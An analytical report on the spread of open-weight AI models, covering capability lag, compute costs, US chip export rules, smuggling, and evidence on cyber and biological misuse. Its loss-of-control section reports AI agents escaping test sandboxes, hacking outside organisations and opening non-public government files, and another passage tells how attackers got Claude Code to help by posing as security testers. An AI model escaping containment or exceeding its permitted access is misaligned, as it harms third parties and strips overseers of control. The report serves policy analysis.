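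Finally, researchers compare different models and use different scores. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight developers took to match the first leading closed model of each. For reasoning models, the gap was 8.5 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to an updated DeepSeek R1. In the current era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

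Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. A trend based on three eras is fragile, and their own experience gives a reason to doubt it, since they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 beat it on their combined score. The data on 17 benchmarks instead show that the lag was shortest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since, but AISI found that the cyber lag narrowed over much of the same period. The evidence does not settle whether open-weight models are catching up overall.

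### The newest models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the latest measurement, covering models released in November and December 2026. It uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At that point Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points, and K3.1 Pro had 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

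The measured lag depends heavily on which benchmarks are used. On the index, the original R1 matched o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview was released. Cloutier and colleagues, using other benchmarks, found that DeepSeek needed a later version of R1 and almost twice as long to match the same model. A 64-day lag on a general index therefore doesn't prove that K3.1 Pro is two months behind on cyberattacks or biology.

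All these comparisons start from a closed model's public release, when its developer may already have had it for months. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming training ended in mid-February 2026. Open-weight developers also hold models back for testing, so the delay cannot simply be added to the lag, but the most advanced capability in existence is usually further ahead of open models than the published figures suggest.

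The lag is also longer for anyone limited to modest hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September 2026 report by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, which found a lag of about 4.4 months. That figure is for models running on hosting companies' machines. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for running it. The best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below.

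According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year. A criminal group that can rent servers can run larger models, so it need not wait that long.

### If a government needs a year

Suppose a government needs a year to get hospitals and power companies to replace vulnerable software, and starts on the day a closed model first shows it can attack that software. If downloadable models lag by four to seven months, anyone could download a model with the same ability five to eight months before the work was finished. With the longer lag of eight to ten months estimated from private benchmarks, hospitals would still be exposed for two to four months. These lags are averages from past models, and the lag for any one ability could be shorter or longer.

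To finish in time, the government would have to start two to eight months before the public could use any model with the new ability, acting on a forecast or a private warning from the developer. It could get some of that time from the months between training and release, if the developer tests for the ability early and tells the government what it finds.

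## Can limits on computing power stop the spread?

A government that can't start its repairs earlier could try to lengthen the capability lag, and most plans for doing so involve limiting compute. Compute is easier to control than know-how, which can cross a border unnoticed. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, made by only a few companies, in a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town. Kembery quotes an influential 2024 paper's description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". The effect of a limit depends on what people want the chips for.

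### Training, adapting and running a model

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, and running the finished model takes about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the training run would take one H100 about 475 years, or 5,000 of them about five weeks.

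Adapting the model means training it a little further, for example to answer in Swahili or to stop refusing harmful requests. With 10 million tokens of examples, this takes a millionth of the compute, or about four hours of work for one chip. (An engineer would actually use several chips at once, because one H100 can't hold all the weights.)

Running the model takes little compute per answer, but the total adds up. A thousand-token answer takes less than a second of chip time. An attack run of 100 million tokens, the length AISI priced, takes about three times as much compute as the adaptation did. Once a company has processed 30 trillion tokens for its customers, it has used as much compute to run the model as to train it.

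A rich state can pay for all of this if it can get the chips. Sierra Leone's government could not pay for a frontier training run, but it could adapt a published model and run it for its own ministries on rented servers. A large criminal group might raise the money for a training run, but would also have to recruit experienced engineers and operate thousands of chips for weeks without attracting attention. It could much more easily rent a few servers to adapt or run a published model. An individual can adapt a small model on a home graphics card, rent a bigger machine for an afternoon, or pay a hosting company by the token to use a model too large to run at home. Individuals and most criminal groups can't afford to run thousands of copies for months, so they can't attack as many targets at once, but they can still carry out attacks.

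### What happens as training gets cheaper

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls every year, because newer chips do more operations per dollar and better methods need fewer operations. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*).

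They distinguish an access effect, in which more actors can afford to reach a fixed level of performance, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the companies that were already ahead. A new ability therefore appears first at the biggest spenders, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually among individuals, by which time the biggest spenders have more capable models.

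Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. This is what it would cost to reach the same performance later, if the requirement falls threefold or sixfold a year:

| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 million | $17 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $460,000 |
| 5 | $410,000 | $13,000 |

The performance effect means that the same budget buys more capability over time. At the slower rate, a company spending $100 million two years from now would get what costs $900 million today, or $3.6 billion at the faster rate. Leading companies have also raised their spending. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

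Threefold and sixfold are close to the two ends of the usual range. Kembery cites an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall a year, with a plausible range of 1.9-fold to 4.8-fold. Multiplying that range by the yearly improvement in chips' performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold, gives a fall in cost of between 2.7-fold and 6.7-fold a year. The current rate could lie outside this range, because the estimate for methods comes from a study by Anson Ho and colleagues whose data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

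Followers may not get the full benefit, because leading companies have become more secretive about their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. But leaders lose their advantage on any task where performance has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and a larger budget now brings almost no improvement. Some harmful tasks may have a similar ceiling, since an attacker who already has a working exploit gains little from a better one.

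### Could small budgets catch up with large ones?

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead for some time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that the lead will shrink until it hardly matters. The argument starts from a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token of text:

L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the training compute, measured in operations. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes only about 30 per cent of the remaining loss above that level. The argument depends on these diminishing returns.

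The paper compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better methods (2.8-fold a year) and better chips (1.4-fold). The gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, when the bigger developer is spending about $70,000. After ten years it is spending roughly $340 million, over 300,000 times as much as its rival, and the gap has shrunk to about 0.09. The timing depends on the exponent, which sets how quickly returns to compute diminish. With an older formula, in which they diminish more slowly, the gap peaks only after about ten years.

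The paper's own data are mixed. On a general knowledge test, cheap-to-run models have closed much of the gap with the best models. But the gap between models of a fixed size and the best models seems to have stayed constant or grown. Epoch's index shows no clear convergence between open-weight and closed models either.

A small difference in loss can also mean a large difference in what a model can do. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent. They are hard to tell apart on a single step, but on a task with 20 steps that must all be right, the first succeeds 82 per cent of the time and the second 36 per cent. The paper makes a similar calculation and finds that leaders keep their advantage longer on tasks with more steps. Continued scaling could therefore be worth the money even when it barely reduces the loss.

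The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and on text written by other models. The paper expresses uncertainty about these methods and notes that in competitive settings, a developer with fast-growing compute might keep widening its lead.

Models also use compute when they run. The paper assumes that this compute can substitute for training compute and has the same diminishing returns. Returns were still large in the Lyptus study, where five times as many tokens let GPT-5.3-Codex complete tasks more than three times as long. A company with more chips can also make more attempts and keep the best result. This advantage applies mainly to hard tasks, and a poorer user can still pay for a long run on the few tasks that matter most to them.

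This dispute over the size of the lead matters less for proliferation than for defence. Neither paper doubts the access effect, and a model that can break into a hospital's network is no less dangerous because a better one exists elsewhere. For defence, if leading developers stay well ahead, their models can find and fix software flaws before cheaper models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a very capable model may struggle to find a cure for a biological agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

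### Where the chips are and who rents them

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the capacity in its records of large AI clusters and China had about 15 per cent, though the records covered only a minority of the world's capacity. That year, University of Oxford researchers found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries, with very few in Africa or South America. Estimates of China's total compute vary so widely that, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, people can only guess whether export controls are succeeding.

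Counting chips by country also misses rental. A company in Shanghai can send a training job to a data centre in Malaysia and download the finished weights without moving any chips. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that even a modest share of US cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute. The institute's 2026 estimate is equivalent to adding a third to the compute China has without renting, so King's figure is nearly twice as high.

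For years, US export rules mostly did not restrict renting out computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that cloud providers also had no binding duty to verify their customers' identities.

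### What US export rules require in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It relaxed the restrictions in January 2026, when BIS began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to Chinese customers case by case. Pillsbury, a law firm, links the change to a deal that gives the US government a 25 per cent fee. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

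A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

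At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations that define a frontier model in California law. They could train the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example in under eight months and, in theory, adapt it in less than a minute. The threshold hinders frontier training but leaves ample computing power for adapting existing models.

Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that dividing a customer's work among linked sites does not avoid the limit, because the sites' capacity is counted together. The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. If a data centre will not give its supplier enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. Chips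 already in place can also need a licence if the data centre starts renting them to restricted customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that centres that were doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Shipments to about 40 countries already needed such licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). US-headquartered recipients in the five new countries are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports.

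BIS has little authority over chips that a Chinese company rents inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American data centre is not an export, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out in May. The November rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears to leave this gap in place. The rule's legal basis is also open to question. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently believing it needed new ones. The rule also abolishes a control on exporting model weights, which the Biden administration introduced in January 2025 and the government never enforced. That control did not apply to published weights.

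### Smuggling

A company in a permitted country can buy chips and send them on to China. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, of doing this. Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). It denies diverting any to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Singapore has looked into possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on elsewhere, and Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

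Nobody knows how large the trade is. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The chips used to develop Chinese models are not a reliable measure of smuggling either. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, they may have rented the chips in Southeast Asia, as some Chinese companies were doing before the new rule. BIS now says that its older rules already covered some of these rentals, such as those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute.

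The United States decides who may have the chips but relies on non-leading states to find out where they go. American agents can't search a Malaysian data centre on their own authority. Singapore's police accompanied them on checks at Megaspeed, and Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. When BIS reviews licence applications for the five countries, it considers how well each enforces export controls. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

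### What compute limits can delay

Limits on computing power most clearly affect developers who want to train a frontier model themselves. A developer held by export controls to a tenth of the leader's effective training budget would be able to match the leader's run after 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year, or after 1.3 years if they fall sixfold. Limits can also slow distillation, which still takes compute.

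Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier than this example suggests. By the same arithmetic, a lag of six months corresponds to an effective training budget between 40 and 60 per cent of the leader's. Either the largest Chinese training runs are not much smaller than American ones, or the companies make up the difference through distillation, rented chips and better engineering. There is no way to observe whether the lag would have been shorter without the controls.

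Because Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, slowing their training also delays everyone who downloads their models. Once the weights are published, a limit on computing power would have to stop people from running the model. Running Kimi K3 takes about 64 chips, and the November rule would let a Chinese company rent roughly ten times as many without a licence. The rule's limit on remote access depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so it does not stop a criminal group based in Brazil or Romania from renting servers.

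Compute limits also miss small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. One H100 could do that in about three days. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models but name biological design tools similar to AlphaFold as a possible exception.

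## What harm could widely available models do across borders?

Limits on compute do little to stop people from running a model once its weights are public, so the risk depends largely on what they could do with it. Most of the concern is about cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI agents that act outside anyone's control. Investigators have real cyberattacks to study, but the best evidence on biological weapons is a single laboratory trial, and the best evidence on loss of control is a short list of incidents. Much of this evidence comes from closed models and may not apply to models anyone can download.

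### Marginal risk

A criminal who breaks into a hospital's network with the help of an AI model might have managed without it, using a search engine, ready-made hacking tools or an older model. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what those other tools allow. The direct way to measure it is to give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and compare their results.

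How much risk a model adds depends on the alternatives it is compared with. When a developer publishes a model's weights, those alternatives include earlier open-weight models and every closed service. A new open-weight model that is weaker than the best closed ones can still add risk if it helps with requests that the closed services block.

Comparing each release only with the previous one can also hide a large cumulative increase. If ten successive releases each raised the number of successful attacks by 10 per cent, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the number would have grown 2.6-fold. A government therefore also needs a fixed baseline, such as the tools criminals had in 2022.

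### Cyberattacks: the tests of Kimi K3

An attacker can reach an internet-connected computer from any country, and malicious software can spread further than its makers intended. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, infected computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. It relied on a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and someone had published online a month earlier. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. WannaCry didn't involve AI, so it is part of the baseline for judging how much harm AI adds.

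In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model. They used two tests, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). The first was ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's public benchmark of 41 Chrome flaws. A model earns credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into a working attack, up to full control of the target. The second was the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI had used on earlier models, again with ten runs.

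| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The US score on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2's result in the second row come from The Decoder, and the other results come from the institutes. Four closed models had finished the whole network attack before K3 did, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten. K3 succeeded in only one run out of ten, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have about a 65 per cent chance of completing the attack on at least one.

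K3's safeguards did not stop it in either test. Nobody had needed to remove them first, since the institutes published their first results on 23 July, before the weights were due for release. The US models ran without the filters ordinary customers face, so for an attacker with only public access, K3's disadvantage is smaller than the table shows.

UK AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They could run only some tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built through it. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They had no comparison group of human hackers using ordinary tools, so the tests measure what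 K3 can do but not how much risk it adds.

Moonshot was more cautious with its next model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version trained without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified those scores, and K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot also said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, so Moonshot could meet this aim and still publish a model as capable as the best closed one. A user with the weights could also train the model on cyber data again.

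### Attacks on record

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware in emails sent to government officials. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, describes it as the first known malware to build AI directly into its workflow. While running, it prompted a language model to generate commands for exploring the computer and stealing data. According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, the model was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5-Coder, which the malware reached through Hugging Face's hosting service. The Ukrainian team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

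That attack involved a Chinese model, an American host, a suspected Russian operator and Ukrainian victims. The model may have added little, since programmers have long written such commands by hand. Hugging Face could have cut off the attackers' access, but no one could have done so if the attackers had run the model on their own servers.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, says Chinese state-linked groups use open-weight models more broadly. It told reporters that these groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group used DeepSeek to write attack code, and another used a Chinese model, probably DeepSeek, against a Taiwanese company's email system. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and attacks may have increased for other reasons. It had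 recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which its researchers think costs hackers too much to run. They said hackers choose DeepSeek because it is cheap and fairly capable and has weak safeguards.

Attackers use closed models too. TeamT5 found that one group posed as an engineer running security tests to get Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. A Chinese company that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank.

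Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked one operator in southern China and distinguished the AI's actions from his own. In May 2026 an agent running on DeepSeek searched for vulnerable systems, chose targets and tried to break in, with no recorded human input after the initial task, but every attempt failed. The operator's manual attacks succeeded, taking data from three organisations, and he repeatedly targeted a government body in Malaysia. On this evidence, AI saved him hours of searching but could not yet replace him. He used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so DeepSeek could in principle have closed his account, as OpenAI did with an account it believes was his.

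The campaign with the widest reach required very little skill. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries, mostly by trying common passwords on devices that required only a password. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the scale to commercial AI services, which the attackers used to plan the attacks and write the tools. AWS does not name the services, so their models could be open-weight or closed. Anyone could already have exploited the weak passwords, but AI let a few people with modest skills do work that would previously have taken a larger and more skilled team.

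In two of these cases, investigators learned what happened because the attackers left their files on publicly accessible servers. In the Chinese operator's case, the AI agent exposed the files by mistake. The evidence about ChatGPT and the think tank came from an open shared drive. A careful group running downloaded weights on its own machines would leave no customer records with an AI company and might never appear in such reports. The public record therefore probably understates the use of open-weight models, by an unknown amount.

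### Biological misuse

Travellers carry contagious diseases across borders. By 11 March 2020, ten weeks after China reported the first cases, Covid-19 had reached 114 countries. If a model helped someone make and release a contagious agent, many of the countries at risk would have no connection to the developer, the user or the laboratory.

The best public evidence on whether models help beginners with the laboratory work is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI tools. The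 others had the internet and the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

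Both groups had the internet, so the trial measured marginal risk directly. But so few people succeeded that it could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would miss a doubling in the odds of success about two-thirds of the time.

Some other results suggest that AI gave modest help. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, and the researchers added this analysis after seeing that success rates were low.

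The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it provides no evidence about skilled users. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong answers that beginners lacked the knowledge to catch. A trained biologist is better able to notice such errors and ask useful follow-up questions. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and materials and tested the steps separately, so it left out the obstacles of finding equipment and combining the steps into one project.

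Models have also improved since the summer of 2025. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that performance in some areas is doubling every eight months. The trial therefore can't establish that the closed models of late 2026 are harmless when beginners use them. Hong and colleagues warn against using its result as an estimate of the worst case.

The result may apply better to open-weight models, which trail closed ones by some months. Kimi K2.6, published in April 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index than GPT-5, one of the models in the trial. The trial's models also ran without safety filters, as a downloaded model can. If open-weight models lag about as far in biology as they do in general, a beginner who downloaded one in the spring of 2026 had roughly the same help as the trial's participants, and that help made little measurable difference to whether they finished.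 By the same reasoning, open-weight models in 2027 will match the stronger closed models of 2026, which are more capable than any the trial tested.

### Loss of control over AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task with little supervision. Loss of control means that the agent acts outside the limits its operator set and, in the worst case, that the operator cannot stop it. This can happen without a malicious user. An agent with internet access can reach computers in any country, as a human hacker can.

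In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia had neither built nor supervised the model. The model had not spread beyond OpenAI, so this was not a case of proliferation, and keeping every model's weights secret would not have prevented it. The incident shows that a frontier model can harm a non-leading state while the developer still holds it, which gives that state a reason to want some influence over how companies test and supervise their agents.

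Other closed models have escaped from their test environments. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reported such escapes in the summer of 2026, including some in which the models went on to hack outside organisations such as Hugging Face. The developers were running these models themselves, so they could shut them down once they noticed.

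The same article describes the one case involving an open-weight model. Frontier Security, a US cybersecurity firm, said Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for testing software) made by AISI, but had not tried to break into anyone else's systems. The account comes from one firm, and neither Moonshot nor AISI had commented when the article appeared. The firm's chief executive concluded that K3 lacks the guardrails of other models and is therefore "a very good hacking model". But refusing to help an attacker and staying inside a sandbox are different abilities, and the US models that escaped had more safeguards than K3. Whether a model escapes also depends on the quality of the sandbox.

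Proliferation would make an incident of this kind harder to end, because no single company could stop every copy, and whoever was running the agent might not notice anything wrong. A closed model that left its sandbox would also need to steal its own weights to keep running elsewhere, which has not happened in any incident reported so far. An open-weight model would not need to, because its files are already public. The evidence of actual harm from loss of control comes from closed models, and the added danger from open-weight ones is inferred from how they work.

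### What defenders gain

Companies and governments can use the same models to protect themselves. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off OpenAI's agents. Moonshot argues that published weights let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. AISI notes that a government with sensitive records can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and that the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model. Customers abroad did not have that assurance with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which they lost in June 2026.

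A model's offensive and defensive uses are hard to separate. Moonshot's internal benchmark covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them, so K3.1 Pro's lower score may mean it is also less useful to defenders. Attackers have an easier job in one respect, since they need only one unrepaired flaw, while defenders have to repair every affected machine. But defenders have lawful access to their own source code and to closed models, which are usually some months ahead of open ones.

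The Hugging Face case is a single example from a company with many AI engineers, and it doesn't settle whether open-weight models help defenders more than attackers. Many victims would gain more from basic precautions than from any model. Stronger passwords and a second login step would have stopped most of the break-ins that AWS describes.

### Which states are least able to defend themselves

The AWS investigation is the best of these sources on who gets hurt, because the attackers scanned the internet indiscriminately. AWS found concentrations of compromised devices in South Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean, West Africa, Southeast Asia and Northern Europe. It gives no figures by country and no totals for devices of this type in each region, so the list can't show that poor countries were hit disproportionately. The attackers moved on to easier targets when they met good defences, and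 Northern Europe's presence on the list suggests that an organisation's own security mattered more than its country's wealth.

National wealth and staffing matter more after a break-in. In April 2022 criminals attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and disabled its tax and customs systems. The new president declared a national emergency the next month, and a second attack then disrupted the public health service. The United States later gave the country $25 million to recover and improve its security. Costa Rica is fairly prosperous and has allies willing to help, and the attackers did not have today's AI models. A poorer state facing several such attacks at once would have fewer specialists and no guarantee of outside help.

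Weak defences in one country can lead to damage in others. The attackers who targeted Ukrainian officials in 2025 sent their emails from an account they had broken into and ran part of the operation from other people's compromised websites.

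## Why could one state outside the rules matter?

How much damage one careless state can do depends on how states' efforts combine. Economists study this as a question about public goods, such as clean air, which benefit everyone, including people who didn't help provide them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Every country gains if developers keep dangerous models under control, so each government has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free riding. A government can tax free riders at home, but no world government exists to tax states. Some public goods are barely affected by a few free riders, while others can be ruined by just one.

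### Three ways for efforts to combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. A rising sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods everyone. The island's protection, G, therefore follows the weakest-link rule G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ), where each g is the height of one owner's dyke.

Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, repeats a textbook example with two landowners. A dyke costs each owner 1, and each gains 2 if both build, so each ends up 1 better off if both build and an owner who builds alone loses 1. Free riding is impossible, because an owner who builds nothing floods their own land too. But the owners need to trust each other, because building is worthwhile only if the neighbour is more than 50 per cent likely to build too. With ten owners and the same costs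 and gains, each would need to be about 93 per cent sure that any given one of the other nine would build.

In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applies this rule and several others to problems between states. For some goods the best single effort is enough, or G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ). His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) gives the example of polio vaccines, which researchers developed in the United States with a private charity's money and the whole world now uses. For other goods the efforts add up, or G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up this way, and Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to make much difference.

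In theory, people should free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most when the single best effort determines the outcome. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found strong support for this. A state that neglects a weakest-link duty may therefore lack money or doubt that others will do their part, rather than be trying to free ride. The last countries with smallpox had strong reasons to eliminate the disease, but some could not afford to. About $100 million in outside aid helped them finish, and by Barrett's figures eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year.

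Brooks objects that Hirshleifer's island is a poor example of the weakest-link rule, because a worried landowner can avoid depending on the neighbour by building a dyke around all of their own land, including the shared boundary. On a square island split down the middle, the landowner would need three sides' worth of dyke instead of two. If the neighbour then uses the shared wall, the pair build five sides' worth in total, when four would have protected the whole island.

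States can do something similar against cyberattacks. A hospital that patches its software is harder to break into from any country, whatever that country's laws. There is no good equivalent against a contagious disease, since closing a border usually only delays its arrival.

### Ten states and fifty

Kovenock and Roberson describe a government's potential terrorist targets as a weakest-link network, because the government must protect all of them while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Similarly, when every state in a group has to prevent the same thing, one state's failure is enough for it to happen.

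Suppose each of ten states has a 5 per cent chance in a year of a serious failure, such as letting a company publish a dangerous model. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten states avoid one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 40 per cent. With 50 states, that chance rises to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. To bring it down to 40 per cent, each of the 50 would have to cut its risk to about 1 per cent.

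If one of the ten states stays outside the rules and has a 50 per cent chance of failure, the total risk rises from 40 to 68 per cent. Even if the other nine never failed, it would still be 50 per cent. But if all 50 states in the larger group each run a 5 per cent risk and one of them eliminates its risk, the total falls by less than half a percentage point. Like the landowners, a state gains much from its own care only if the others are careful too.

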